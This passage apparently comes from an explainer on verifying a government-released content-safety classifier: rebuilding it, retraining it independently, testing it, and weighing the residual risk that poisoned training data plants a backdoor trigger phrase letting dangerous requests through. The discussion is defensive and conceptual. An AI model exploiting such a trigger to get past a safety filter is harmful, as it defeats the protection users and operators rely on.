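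The company's engineers read the code, build the program themselves and get a file identical to the agency's. The signature on the weights is valid. When the engineers apply the published rule the agency used to set the threshold, they get the same number. They now know that they have the program the agency meant to release, but they know very little about what its weights will do.

A university then trains the classifier again, using its own random numbers. Two of its staff have government clearance to handle the 2,000 withheld messages. The new copy agrees with the agency's on 9,960 of 10,000 test messages, and the other 40 are borderline cases. The agency's copy could still have a hidden trigger, but the company can use the university's copy instead, which would be unaffected by any tampering with the agency's weights or random numbers.

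Next, an independent laboratory tests the university's copy on 1,000 dangerous requests of its own. The classifier blocks 940 of them, or 94%, give or take about 1.5 percentage points. The company has now measured the most likely problem, which is that the classifier misses some dangerous requests even if nobody planted a back door.

The training data is harder to check. The agency chose all 30,000 messages, and a small number of them could teach any copy to let through requests containing a certain phrase, even if the university trained it honestly. Scanners might miss such a trigger. Only people with government clearance have read the withheld messages, and the company cannot tell whether the agency left out some kinds of request. Most of the work must also be repeated when the agency releases new training data.

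The company might reasonably use the classifier anyway if it keeps its other safeguards, since the classifier can only block messages. The company could also ask the university to train a second classifier on data from a different government, and block any message that either classifier rejects. To get past both, somebody would have to plant the same trigger in both sets of data or find a request that both classifiers missed by accident. Using two classifiers would also cause more false alarms. If each wrongly blocks 1% of harmless messages, together they could block up to 2%.
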